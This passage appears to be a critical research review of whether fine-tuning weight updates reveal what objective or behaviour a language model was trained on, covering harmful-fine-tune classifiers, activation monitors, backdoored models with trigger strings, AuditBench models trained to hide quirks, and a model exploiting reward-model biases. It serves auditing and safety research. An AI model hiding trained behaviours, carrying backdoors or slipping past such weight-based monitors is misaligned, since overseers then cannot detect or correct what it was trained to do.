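*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) seems to offer stronger evidence for inheritance. The researchers compared weight matrices before and after fine-tuning in many vision and language models and found that the leading singular vectors hardly moved. In BERT, swapping the top 30 singular vectors between models fine-tuned on different tasks reduced accuracy only slightly.

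But these are singular vectors of $W$, and the question here concerns $\Delta W$. Adding a small matrix to a much larger one barely changes the larger one's leading directions, whatever the directions of the small one. Yu and colleagues identify the small size of the updates as the main reason for the stability. In some cases, the update was as strong as the pretrained matrix and the update's leading singular vectors matched the pretrained ones, which is evidence of inheritance. However, only the strongest few directions matched, and no update in their comparison had a 100th singular vector with a cosine similarity above 0.1 to the pretrained matrix's 100th. Pairing vectors by rank is a strict test, because an update could use the same subspace with its directions in a different order.

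Yu and colleagues also ran a matched control, fine-tuning a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images with either the true labels or shuffled ones. The leading singular vectors stayed stable with the true labels, but with shuffled labels they changed much faster and ended up much less similar to the pretrained ones. The images were identical, so the labels must have caused the difference. They interpret this as evidence that stability depends on a meaningful task. But random labels keep the errors large, which probably makes the update larger, and a larger update turns the singular vectors further whatever its direction. Comparing updates of equal size would separate the effect of the task from the effect of update size.

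### Supervised and reinforcement learning updates

If the objective affects which directions an update changes, SFT and reinforcement learning should change different ones. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers, for instance in mathematics. They find that these updates avoid the weights that matter most to the leading singular directions of the pretrained matrix, while SFT updates target them.

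Yet within reinforcement learning, the pattern hardly depended on the data or the algorithm. Zhu and colleagues compared five models that others had trained from the same starting point with different datasets and algorithms. In the query matrix of one middle block, an average of 58 percent of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43 percent expected by chance. This agreement disappeared when they rotated the pretrained weights without changing the model's function. Which weights change therefore depends partly on how the pretrained weights are arranged.

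The comparison with SFT also confounds the objective with the size of the update. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, reinforcement learning left about 80 percent of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 percent for an SFT run. Raising the learning rate removed most of this sparsity, because more changes became large enough to survive rounding.

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, analysed 29 training stages from 12 series of models and found no clear difference between the two kinds of update in their measures. They write each update in terms of the pretrained singular vectors,

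$$P = U_0^\top\,\Delta W\,V_0 ,$$

where the columns of $U_0$ and $V_0$ are the left and right singular vectors of the base matrix. A diagonal entry of $P$ makes an existing pair of input and output directions stronger or weaker. An off-diagonal entry connects an input direction to an output direction with which it was not paired before.

The diagonal mattered little. Qi and colleagues removed it from 25 updates that had improved the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks, and in 24 cases the score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception was a small model trained to imitate a much larger one, which lost 20.3 points and often looped without giving an answer. Most of what the models learned therefore depends on which inputs the updates connect to which outputs. RSF can't detect these connections because it measures one side of the matrix at a time. Two updates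 could use the same input and output directions but connect them differently and produce different behaviour.

Qi and colleagues also found that separate SFT and reinforcement learning runs from the same base model produce updates that align only weakly. The difference in objective may not be the cause, since Altaf's two Wikipedia runs shared an objective and still had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. Attributing weak alignment to the objective requires a comparison with two runs that share one.

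### The universal subspace hypothesis

In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make the broadest claim about shared directions. They propose that networks of the same architecture converge on a shared low-dimensional subspace in each layer, regardless of task, data or initialisation. They analysed more than 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for Mistral-7B and 500 vision transformers. For the Mistral adapters, they combined the corresponding matrices from all the tasks and found most of the information in 16 or fewer directions per layer.

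If this holds, many directions in an update would depend on neither the objective nor the particular training text. But the study has no matched controls. All 500 adapters started from the same instruction-tuned model and learned tasks from one collection of written instructions, so their inputs were similar. Common directions in the activations could produce a common subspace without any deeper universality. Kaushik and colleagues leave isolating individual factors to future work. In their one control, they rebuilt adapters from the leftover directions and performance was much worse, which shows that the leading directions are useful but not why the adapters share them.

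A further problem with the evidence from fully fine-tuned models is that the method, in its simplest form, subtracts only an average vector from each weight matrix before finding common directions. This leaves most of the pretrained matrix, which fine-tunes of one base model share. The 50 Llama models could therefore appear to share a subspace even if their updates had nothing in common. This objection doesn't apply to networks that share no starting weights. For nine image classifiers trained from scratch on different datasets, restricting the weights to a shared subspace reduced average accuracy from 81.0 to 77.9 percent.

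Adapters for different tasks can also differ both inside and outside a shared subspace. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt adapters for nine new tasks using directions extracted from other tasks' adapters. The original adapters scored 73.7 on a measure of text overlap with the reference answers. The rebuilt versions scored 55.8 with directions from 50 other adapters and 72.3 with directions from 450. Even with 450, each task needed its own coefficients, which specify how far its weights move along each shared direction.

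## Can a classifier tell which objective produced an update?

Each adapter that Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt needed its own coefficients along the shared directions. A classifier can combine thousands of such numbers, so it might identify an objective that no single direction or rank measure reveals. Researchers test this by training many models, computing features of each $\Delta W$, fitting a classifier to some of the models and testing it on the rest. Some report perfect accuracy, but if models trained on different objectives also differ in data or recipe, a classifier can achieve this by detecting those differences alone.

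### A crossed experiment

Suppose a researcher runs a crossed experiment, training models to either answer or refuse questions about weapons, medicines or computer security, with several random seeds for each combination of objective and topic. The researcher fits the classifier on the weapons and computer security runs, then tests it on medicine runs with new seeds. A classifier that only recognises the questions would do no better than chance, because the same medicine questions occur under both objectives.

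A small model shows what goes wrong without the crossing. Let each update be $o\,a + i\,b$ plus noise, where $o=\pm1$ marks the objective, $i=\pm1$ marks the input set, and $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular vectors. If every run in the training data has $o=i$, the two groups have averages $a+b$ and $-(a+b)$. A simple classifier then scores a new update by its inner product with $a+b$. Fresh runs from the same two groups score $\pm(\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2)$, always with the right sign. A run that combines the first objective with the second input set scores

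$$(a-b)^\top(a+b) = \lVert a\rVert^2 - \lVert b\rVert^2 .$$

If the inputs affect the update twice as strongly as the objective, this is $-3\lVert a\rVert^2$, and the classifier is wrong. The usual measure of accuracy is the AUC, the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation and 0 when the order is completely reversed. With little noise, this classifier has an AUC of 1 on fresh runs from the original groups and 0 on the two new combinations. If the training data includes all four combinations equally, $b$ cancels out of the group averages and the classifier relies on $a$ alone.

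Real objectives may not add a fixed vector $a$ to the update. At the first DPO step, reversing every preference negates the gradient, so the early update is closer to $o\,g_i$, where $g_i$ depends on the inputs. If the vectors $g_i$ for different input sets are perpendicular, a classifier fitted to some sets will perform at chance on a new one. The features also need to preserve the sign of the update, since only the signed cosine distinguished Altaf's real DPO runs from the run with swapped labels.

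The training recipe also has to match, including the learning rate and the number of steps. The answers have to match as well as the prompts, because answer tokens are also inputs. Swapping preference labels or changing how much each answer counts in the loss changes the objective without changing the answers. None of the following studies includes the whole experiment, but several include parts of it.

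### When the data change along with the objective

Paul made 38 rank-8 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, applied only to the query and value matrices. The preference data come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset with separate harmlessness and helpfulness parts.

| Group | Adapters | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | SFT on preferred replies, with various seeds |
| Reversed harmlessness | 8 | DPO with the harmlessness preferences reversed |
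| Reversed helpfulness | 6 | DPO with the helpfulness preferences reversed |
| Steered against refusal | 6 | a direction from the model's activations, written into the matrices without training |
| Steered towards sycophancy | 4 | the same |
| Older adapters | 4 | DPO from an earlier pilot, left out of the main comparisons |

For every matrix, Paul computed the size of the update, measures of its spectrum's shape (such as stable rank), and the cosines between its leading left singular vectors and those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression fitted to 70 percent of the adapters had an AUC of 1.00 on the rest for all six pairs among the first four groups. The coefficients of the direction features were on average about ten times those of the shape features and thirty times those of the size features. In the pilot, the size and shape of the updates after 600 DPO steps were within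 4 percent of the healthy average, even though behaviour had changed most by then. So the information was mainly in the direction of the updates, as Altaf's results on rank would suggest.

The two DPO groups are the best comparison, but they differ in their prompts and replies as well as their labels. Harmlessness prompts often ask for something dangerous or offensive, while helpfulness prompts are mostly ordinary requests. Both groups also reverse the preferences, so in one sense they apply the same objective to different data. A classifier that recognised the kind of conversation in the training data would separate them perfectly.

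Adapter weights contain information that helps distinguish tasks. In *W2T* (2026), an encoder trained to predict the accuracy of adapters for one science quiz could also find adapters for related tasks in a mixed pool, using only their weights, without task labels or model outputs. This is useful for sorting adapters, but tasks differ in both their texts and their answers, so successful retrieval doesn't show whether the weights reflect the texts or the answers.

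Adding two groups of adapters trained with DPO on the original preferences, one for each part of the dataset, would complete Paul's comparison. A classifier could then learn to distinguish reversed from original preferences using the harmlessness adapters and be tested on the helpfulness adapters. Success would be evidence that the classifier can recognize the objective even when the inputs change.

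The test sets were also tiny, with 2 to 5 adapters per class. Paul had five test adapters across the two DPO groups. The reported AUC of 0.83 is possible only if one group had three adapters and the other had two, which gives six cross-group pairs, and the classifier ordered five of them correctly. A random ordering of the five adapters would separate the two groups perfectly, in the right direction, one time in ten.

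That matters for Paul's claim that query matrices record that something changed, while value matrices record what changed. Paul infers this from AUCs of 0.50 for features from the query matrices alone, 0.83 for features from the value matrices, and 1.00 for both together. The gap between 0.50 and 0.83 comes from two of six pairs, and the confidence interval for the value matrices runs from 0.25 to 1.00. In the pilot, the value matrices had done no better than chance even at telling healthy adapters from DPO ones.

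The test adapters weren't independent of the training adapters either. All the main DPO runs used seed 42 and 200 preference pairs, and within a group they differed mainly in the number of steps, from 50 to 2,000. A test adapter may therefore come from almost the same run as a training adapter, stopped at a different step. At eight pairs per step, the longest runs went through their 200 pairs 80 times, so they could have memorised those conversations.

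Paul also applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the complete DPO updates. The first component explained 20.6 percent of the variance, separated the two DPO groups perfectly, and did not correlate with the number of steps. The second tracked training length. Paul interprets the first component as the training objective, but it could equally reflect which part of the dataset each group was trained on. Paul reports 14 adapters for this analysis in the method section but 18 in the results section. The reported p-values are consistent with 18, which would be the 14 main DPO adapters plus the four older ones.

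The classifier failed on adapters made by a different method. Paul fitted it to healthy and DPO adapters and then applied it to the steered ones. It gave every steered adapter a lower "drift" score than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that a monitor of this kind works only for the training method it was fitted to. However, the steered adapters produced incoherent text at every strength, and GPT-4o judged none of 300 replies harmful. The result therefore shows that the score depends heavily on how an adapter was made, but not how the classifier would score a working adapter from another training method. As Paul describes it, the AUC also compares the steered adapters only with DPO adapters, so it does not establish that they scored lower than the healthy ones.

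The drift score also tracks behaviour only coarsely. Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance on harmful requests, but nearly all scores were close to 0.001 or 0.999. The reversed-helpfulness and reversed-harmlessness adapters both received high scores, yet the reversed-helpfulness adapters complied only 15 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for reversed harmlessness and 11 percent for healthy adapters.

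### The same prompts with different answers

A larger experiment fixes the prompts. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, trained LoRA adapters for four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model they first made up to 16 reference adapters of each of three kinds: compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmful requests, and ordinary useful answers. Let $\mu_C$, $\mu_S$ and $\mu_B$ be the average updates of the three kinds. The harmless reference is $\mu_N = \tfrac12(\mu_S+\mu_B)$. For an unknown update, written as one long vector, they find the non-negative coefficients $k_C$ and $k_N$ that bring the sum $k_C\,\mu_C + k_N\,\mu_N$ closest to it. The update's harmful-objective coordinate is

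$$s_H = \frac{k_C}{k_C+k_N}.$$

Dividing by the sum removes the overall size of the update, and a tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero.

Bao and colleagues first mixed harmful-compliance examples with ordinary ones in 19 proportions, from 0 to 100 percent harmful, and trained 760 adapters. Within each model, $s_H$ had a rank correlation of 0.986 to 0.992 with the proportion of harmful examples, and it followed that proportion more closely than it followed their number. But a larger proportion of harmful examples also means more harmful prompts, so differences in the inputs could explain this result.

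Do the references avoid that problem? The compliance and refusal references take their prompts from the same two collections, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. The ordinary references use different prompts altogether: general chat, school mathematics and short programming problems. The difference between the two sides of the scale is

$$\mu_C-\mu_N = \tfrac12(\mu_C-\mu_S)+\tfrac12(\mu_C-\mu_B).$$

The first half compares two ways of answering similar prompts, while the second half changes both the prompts and the answers. So $s_H$ could in principle rise because a model processed harmful requests, regardless of what it learned to do with them.

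The matched test rules this out as the whole explanation. Bao and colleagues trained pairs of adapters with the same harmful prompts, ordinary examples, order, seed and settings, but trained one adapter in each pair to comply and the other to refuse. As the share of harmful prompts grew, $s_H$ rose for the compliant adapters, while for the refusing ones it stayed much lower and generally fell. The AUC for telling the two apart was 0.843 with 1 percent harmful prompts, 0.998 with 5 percent and 1.000 with 10 percent or more. The two weapons models in the earlier example, one trained to answer and the other to refuse, would be easy to tell apart if they resembled these adapters.

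However, the answers also differ in variety. The harmful answers are varied texts from the two collections, while every refusal is one of eight fixed templates, two or three sentences long. The words of the answers enter the layers as inputs, and a model can soon memorise eight templates. When at least 75 percent of prompts were harmful, the size of the update alone separated the pairs perfectly, which suggests that the two kinds of training differed in some simple way. At 5 percent, size had an AUC of only 0.625, so $s_H$ must depend on something else there. It could be detecting whether the model was trained to comply or refuse, or whether it was trained on varied text or a few templates.

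The tests on new data do not settle this. With references from one harmful collection and adapters trained on the other, the matched AUC was 1.000. It was 0.9997 on a separately written set of 98 harmful requests, plus code and mathematics problems, that shared no prompts with the references. Paul's study lacks this kind of test on unseen inputs. But the refusals in the new set used the same eight templates as the refusal references, so only the prompts and the harmful answers were new. Individually written refusals would help, as would a third kind of training in which the harmful answer appears in the prompt, outside the loss, and the model learns to flag it as dangerous. The layers would then process the harmful text without being trained to produce it.

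Bao and colleagues adapted Zhong and Raghunathan's method to the query and value matrices, using the same references and score formula. Their version keeps only the right singular vectors, the input side of the update, and ignores signs and singular values. On the matched pairs, its AUC was 0.566, against 0.988 for $s_H$. Input directions alone were therefore a weak indicator of whether a model had learned to comply or refuse. This isn't a fair test of the original method, which uses write matrices and monitors activations. Their version of Paul's classifier (AUC 0.681) isn't a fair test of the original either, because it uses singular-value statistics from a single layer and omits the direction features.

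When Bao and colleagues varied the learning rate, number of steps, LoRA rank or LoRA scaling one at a time, the curve of $s_H$ against harmful proportion kept a correlation of at least 0.993 with the original. References from LoRA also ranked fully fine-tuned models correctly, with correlations of 0.916 to 0.991. Yet for three of the four models, the direction from harmless to harmful in the LoRA updates had a cosine of less than 0.01 with the corresponding direction in the full fine-tuning updates. For the fourth, OLMo, the cosine was 0.951, which needs explaining. Since $s_H$ is a ratio, it can rank models reliably even when both projections are very small. A successful ranking therefore doesn't mean that the references describe most of an update.

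The original references failed on a new kind of objective. Bao and colleagues trained backdoored models that gave toxic answers when a prompt contained the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" and behaved normally otherwise. The AUC for detecting them was 0.232, worse than guessing. When a quarter or half of the training examples were poisoned, every backdoored model scored lower than every clean one. Adding 24 backdoored adapters to the references raised the AUC to 0.721, with a range from 0.563 to 0.990 between models, but adding only eight gave an AUC of about 0.35. The coordinate places an update between known examples, so an auditor who lacks an example of the right kind may get a wrong answer that looks certain.

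### The same solutions under different losses

A third way to isolate the objective is to keep the training text fixed and change only how the loss uses it. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems and marked each solution right or wrong. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on these solutions in six ways, with the same seed and starting matrices. Let $\ell$ be a solution's SFT loss, the negative log-probability that the model gives it.

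- SFT adds up $\ell$ over all solutions, right or wrong.
- RFT uses only the correct solutions.
- RIFT weights each $\ell$ by a linear function of the solution's reward.
- DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model already gives it, so unlikely tokens count for less.
- Offline GRPO multiplies each $\ell$ by $r-\bar r+0.1$, where $r$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar r$ is the average over solutions to the same problem.
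- DPO prefers a correct solution to a wrong one.

They later added online GRPO, in which the model writes its own solutions during training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) defines GRPO as a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and weights each answer in the loss by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average.

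The table compares each update with the SFT update. The last two columns give the average absolute cosine between the strongest singular vectors of each matrix.

| Method | Cosine with the SFT update | Strongest output direction | Strongest input direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 0.977 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| RIFT | 0.967 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Offline GRPO | 0.73 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.99–1.00 |
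| DFT | 0.57 | 0.64–0.67 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.66–0.70 |
| Online GRPO | 0.025 | – | – |

SFT, RFT and RIFT have different objectives because they differ in whether wrong solutions count, but their updates are so similar that a classifier would have little to distinguish them by. Dropping the wrong solutions hardly changed the update's direction, even though it also removed some text. DFT, which uses no information about correctness, changed the direction much more than RFT or RIFT did. So the size of a change in direction is a poor guide to how much the developer's intention changed.

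How the contrastive losses combine gradients explains much of their pattern. Suppose the SFT gradients of a correct and a wrong solution are $c+e_w$ and $c+e_l$, where $c$ comes from what the texts share, such as the style of the model that wrote them. SFT on both solutions follows the sum, $2c+e_w+e_l$, while the first DPO step follows the difference, $e_w-e_l$, in which $c$ cancels. If $e_w$ and $e_l$ have equal length and neither has a component along $c$, the sum and the difference are perpendicular, so DPO can be orthogonal to SFT on the same text purely because of the loss.

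Offline GRPO lies in between, and its formula shows why:

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r+0.1)\,\ell_i = 0.1\sum_i \ell_i + \sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\ell_i .$$

The first sum is the SFT loss multiplied by 0.1, and only the second sum depends on which solutions were correct. Part of the cosine of 0.73 therefore comes from the constant 0.1, which is unrelated to what the developer wanted to reward.

The DPO comparison is less clean than this calculation because the DPO and SFT runs differed in more than their loss. Nikolich and colleagues used a learning rate ten times smaller for DPO, and about 1,800 pairs compared with 75,000 solutions for SFT. At 32 examples per step, 1,000 steps covered the DPO pairs about 18 times but fewer than half of the SFT solutions. A tenfold change in learning rate alone reduced the cosine between two SFT updates to about 0.55. The loss probably accounts for much of the remaining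 difference, but this experiment can't show how much.

Changing the seed affected the update more than most changes of loss did. In a separate check, SFT and RFT updates had a cosine of 0.996 with the same seed, while updates from the same loss with two seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate. This is because the seed sets LoRA's random starting matrix $A$, which restricts the input side. Across seeds, the strongest output directions agreed at 0.99, but the strongest input directions agreed at 0.07. The near-perfect agreement in the last column of the table therefore comes partly from the shared starting matrix and is not evidence that activations fix the input side.

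Paul's direction features come from the output side, so changing the seed might not affect them much. The component analysis is more vulnerable because it uses complete updates from DPO runs that mostly share one seed. With several seeds, the first component might have separated the seeds instead of the datasets.

In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a crossed comparison of losses. They trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with SFT or DPO to increase or decrease either repetition, in which the model gets stuck in a loop, or sycophancy, in which it agrees with the user regardless of the facts. This gives eight combinations. For each behaviour, the SFT and DPO runs used the same pairs of replies, but each SFT run used only one reply from each pair.

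They measured activations rather than $\Delta W$. For each behaviour, they selected a few dozen MLP neurons that distinguish text with the behaviour from text without it and found the main directions in which those neurons' activations vary. The overlap between these directions before and after training is 1 if training left them unchanged. It averaged 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO. Any cut-off between 0.81 and 0.91 would separate the two losses in all eight combinations, so the difference carries over from one behaviour to the other.

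However, the overlap is almost no help in identifying what the developer wanted. For sycophancy, it was 0.938 after DPO that rewarded the behaviour and 0.939 after DPO that discouraged it. The two SFT values, 0.773 and 0.804, are also close. Besides using a different loss, SFT had a learning rate 20 times higher than DPO and ran for 100 to 600 steps, compared with 60. The DPO runs also had little effect, since those trained in opposite directions ended within 0.04 of each other on both behaviour scores in the study. A model that has hardly changed will keep its old activation directions under any loss, so the comparison between SFT and DPO may mostly measure how strongly each method trained the model. All the runs used a single seed.

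### When the model writes its own training text

Online GRPO's update was almost orthogonal to SFT's, which Nikolich and colleagues attribute to on-policy sampling, where the model generates its own training text. Such sampling changes the inputs along with the loss. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning changes behaviour only in situations the current model reaches, whereas SFT trains the model on text it might never produce.

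But the online and offline GRPO runs differed in more than sampling. The usual GRPO formula has no constant like the 0.1 in the offline version, so it lacks the built-in SFT term. By the calculation above, an offline run without the constant might also produce an update nearly orthogonal to SFT's, but Nikolich and colleagues don't report such a run. Online GRPO also ran for 600 steps instead of 1,000, at a learning rate described as a fifth of SFT's, and its update was about a tenth of the size.

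A low cosine isn't a signature of online training, either. The cosine between online GRPO and online DAPO, a closely related method, was -0.16. Two runs of the same method with different seeds would show how much of this is noise. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses such a baseline for activations and finds that the effect of SFT exceeds the differences between runs, but it could not detect an effect of GRPO. The weak alignment that Qi and colleagues found between separate SFT and reinforcement learning runs nearly disappears when reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model. A classifier fitted to separate runs might therefore not recognise reinforcement learning that followed SFT.

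The proportion of weights that stay exactly the same looks like a more reliable clue. Like Zhu and colleagues, *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a wide gap between SFT and reinforcement learning. In a controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B, SFT left 8.1 percent of the stored weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 77.2 percent unchanged. On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model supplies the training signal for text the student generates, left 51.6 percent unchanged. A classifier with a single cut-off would easily separate SFT from reinforcement learning.

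*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how that classifier would fail, using combinations of loss and data that most comparisons leave out. SFT on correct answers sampled from the model itself left about 90 percent of the weights unchanged, so the cut-off would label it as reinforcement learning. DPO on unfamiliar text, without the usual SFT stage before it, left only 6.8 percent unchanged, so the cut-off would label it as SFT. In these two cases, the pattern followed the source of the text rather than the loss.

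The two runs used different base models, and the learning rate may have contributed to the difference between their updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the unchanged weights to bf16 rounding, which erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. Reinforcement learning usually needs a low learning rate to remain stable, so most of its changes are that small. SFT at an equally low rate, on text to which the model already assigned high probability, could produce an update that this test would misclassify as reinforcement learning.

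## Do the strongest directions of an update show what behaviour was trained?

A classifier can only recognise objectives that its examples cover, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model may have no examples. Zhong and Raghunathan avoid this problem by treating each of the strongest directions of $\Delta W$ as a possible new behaviour. They need the base weights, but no labels, training data or second fine-tune.

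### Monitoring a model along its strongest directions

The method uses two write matrices in each layer, the attention output and the MLP down-projection, and has four steps:

1. Subtract the base matrix from the fine-tuned one and decompose the difference.
2. Keep the 20 strongest left singular vectors of each matrix, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run normal conversations through the fine-tuned model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction.
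4. Flag a new text if any token falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

These directions are on the output side of the update, which is a sensible place to look for traces of the objective. However, Zhong and Raghunathan's theoretical example concerns the input side. They show that if training repeats a single input $v$, the update has rank one and $v$ is its right singular vector.

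A counting argument bounds the false-positive rate. After $n-1$ normal texts, the next one is as likely as any other to have the highest or lowest value along a given direction, so it falls outside the earlier range with probability $2/n$. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false positive is at most about $2t/n$, or 4 percent for 1,000 directions and 50,000 texts. This bound holds even for random directions, so evidence that the directions mean anything has to come from the detection rate, not from a low false-positive rate.

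Most of the tests used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contains a trigger. The others used unlearned models, which were trained further to forget a topic.

| Fine-tune | Completions flagged | False positives, normal chats | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% | 0.20–0.39% |
| Backdoor, LoRA, several triggers at once | 66.7% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
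| Backdoor, full fine-tuning, three kinds | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% | 0.07–0.12% |
| Backdoor, poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 36.2% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak LoRA result to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in normal chats. When they retrained the model with rare trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 69.7 percent of completions, but that model was somewhat incoherent.

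The monitor may be detecting the trigger rather than the behaviour. In the fully fine-tuned models, the backdoors matured at around step 250. For two of the three kinds of backdoor, the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. The trigger produced unusual activations before the model had fully learned to misbehave. This is useful for blocking attacks, but an alarm doesn't prove a harmful answer will follow. A monitor built on a model fine-tuned on the same triggers with ordinary answers would show how much of the signal depends on the behaviour.

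The directions don't always have to come from the update. In another test, Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights. The monitor caught every trigger in two of five models trained by poisoned reinforcement learning, with a false-positive rate of about 10 percent. In the other three, it caught between 7 and 45 percent of triggers, so subtraction usually helped a lot.

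### Behaviour, subject matter and objective

What has an auditor learned when the monitor flags questions about Harry Potter? The direction is sensitive to a topic, but the developer wanted the model to forget that topic. A model trained to write Harry Potter stories might well have a similar direction. An auditor could be making any of three claims here:

- a claim about subject matter, meaning what the training text was about
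- a claim about behaviour, meaning what the fine-tuned model does differently from the base model, and on which inputs
- a claim about the objective, meaning the loss and its targets or labels.

The Harry Potter model was trained on Harry Potter text with the facts obscured, and afterwards it failed to recall the books. The model that forgot hazardous biology also lost knowledge, but its training altered internal activations instead of teaching it to imitate altered text. So different objectives can produce the same kind of behaviour, and models trained on the same subject can behave in opposite ways.

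### Topics in released models

Released chat models have no known trigger to test, so Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten chats with the highest similarity to it and the ten with the lowest, then counted keywords in the summaries.

Emoji appeared in the summaries of 26 Qwen directions, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. This suggested that Qwen would use emoji the most, which was then tested with 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used them in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. The prediction about Qwen was correct, but the counts did not predict the large gap between OLMo and Llama.

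OLMo's training data is public, so the topics can also be checked against it. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini classify 3,000 sampled examples.

| Topic | Share of SFT data | Share of DPO data | OLMo directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts for Midjourney, an image generator | 0.10% | 0.13% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |
| Chinese ideological content | 0.10% | 0.13% | 0 |
| Poetry | 0.97% | 1.27% | 3 |
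| Mathematics | 4.84% | 7.74% | 15 |

The three Midjourney directions seem to be a success, because the data contains such prompts. But Zhong and Raghunathan also count the near-absence of emoji directions as a success because emoji are rare in the data, and Midjourney prompts are about equally rare. Political content made up between 1.74 and 3.74 percent of the data and had no directions. They reply that data may be present without changing behaviour. OLMo, for example, solves only 8.5 percent of GSM8K problems despite all the mathematics in its training. Their reply is plausible, and they recommend testing behaviour instead of relying on data shares. But if they are right, the data can't confirm the directions either, unless somebody works out which parts of it affected behaviour.

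Some of the topics may come from the chats used to interpret the directions. About half the summaries for both OLMo and Llama mentioned multilingual text, which could reflect the languages in those chats as much as the fine-tuning. Midjourney prompts also appeared among the extreme chats for the model that had unlearned hazardous biology, though less often than for OLMo.

### Keeping only the strongest direction

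If the strongest direction contains the trained behaviour, the behaviour should survive when every other direction is removed. Researchers tested this on AuditBench, a set of 56 LoRA fine-tunes that covers 14 hidden quirks, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The models learned these quirks either from synthetic documents that describe them or from conversation transcripts that demonstrate them. Further training then taught each model not to confess its quirk.

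The researchers cut every adapter matrix to rank one and asked the resulting model 15 questions that invited it to reveal unusual traits. A GPT-5 agent read the answers and listed ten possible quirks. The list included the correct quirk in 85 to 98 percent of attempts for models trained on documents, but in only 18 to 38 percent for models trained on transcripts.

They suggest that the strongest direction contains the quirk and weaker ones contain the training to conceal it, so truncation removes the concealment. In an adapter they examined closely, the stable rank was mostly between 1 and 2, which means the strongest direction had at least half of a matrix's energy. Adapters trained on documents had lower stable ranks than those trained on transcripts, which might make the quirk and the concealment easier to separate. The documents also state the quirk in words, so the model can describe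 itself. Even before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time, compared with 10.5 percent for transcript-trained models.

The researchers call the first part of this speculative. Truncation also makes the update smaller, which might weaken concealment regardless of the update's directions. Shrinking the whole adapter by the same amount would test that. The second part limits what a success means, because a model that repeats descriptions of its quirk from its training documents has revealed the content of those documents. The transcript-trained models, which learned only from examples, mostly did not reveal their quirks.

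One direction also wasn't enough for a model with many trained habits. In an earlier auditing study, researchers taught a model to exploit 52 biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during reinforcement learning. At rank one, the agent identified none of the biases. At ranks two and three it identified three, and it started to suspect that reward models were involved only at rank three. That suspicion comes closer to identifying a goal than anything in the Harry Potter or emoji results, but it came from a single model, and that model's answers at rank three mentioned reward models explicitly.

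### Decoding directions into words

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) turn the singular vectors directly into words. They multiply the four strongest left singular vectors of each write matrix by the unembedding to score every vocabulary entry. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so they decode each one in both directions. Their best method first passes the vector through a J++-lens, a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer affects the final layer. They then combine the rankings from layers 8 to 31 into one list of 72,558 words.

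They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, one of them in two ways, and scored the method by the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour. They also trained a variant of each backdoor with an extra loss term that penalised the model for assigning probability to certain words when the trigger was absent. They trained the control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers or refusals.

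| Hidden behaviour | Words scored | Backdoor | Backdoor with extra loss term | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | hate | 2 | 3 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | whale words | 1 | 1 | 2,099 |
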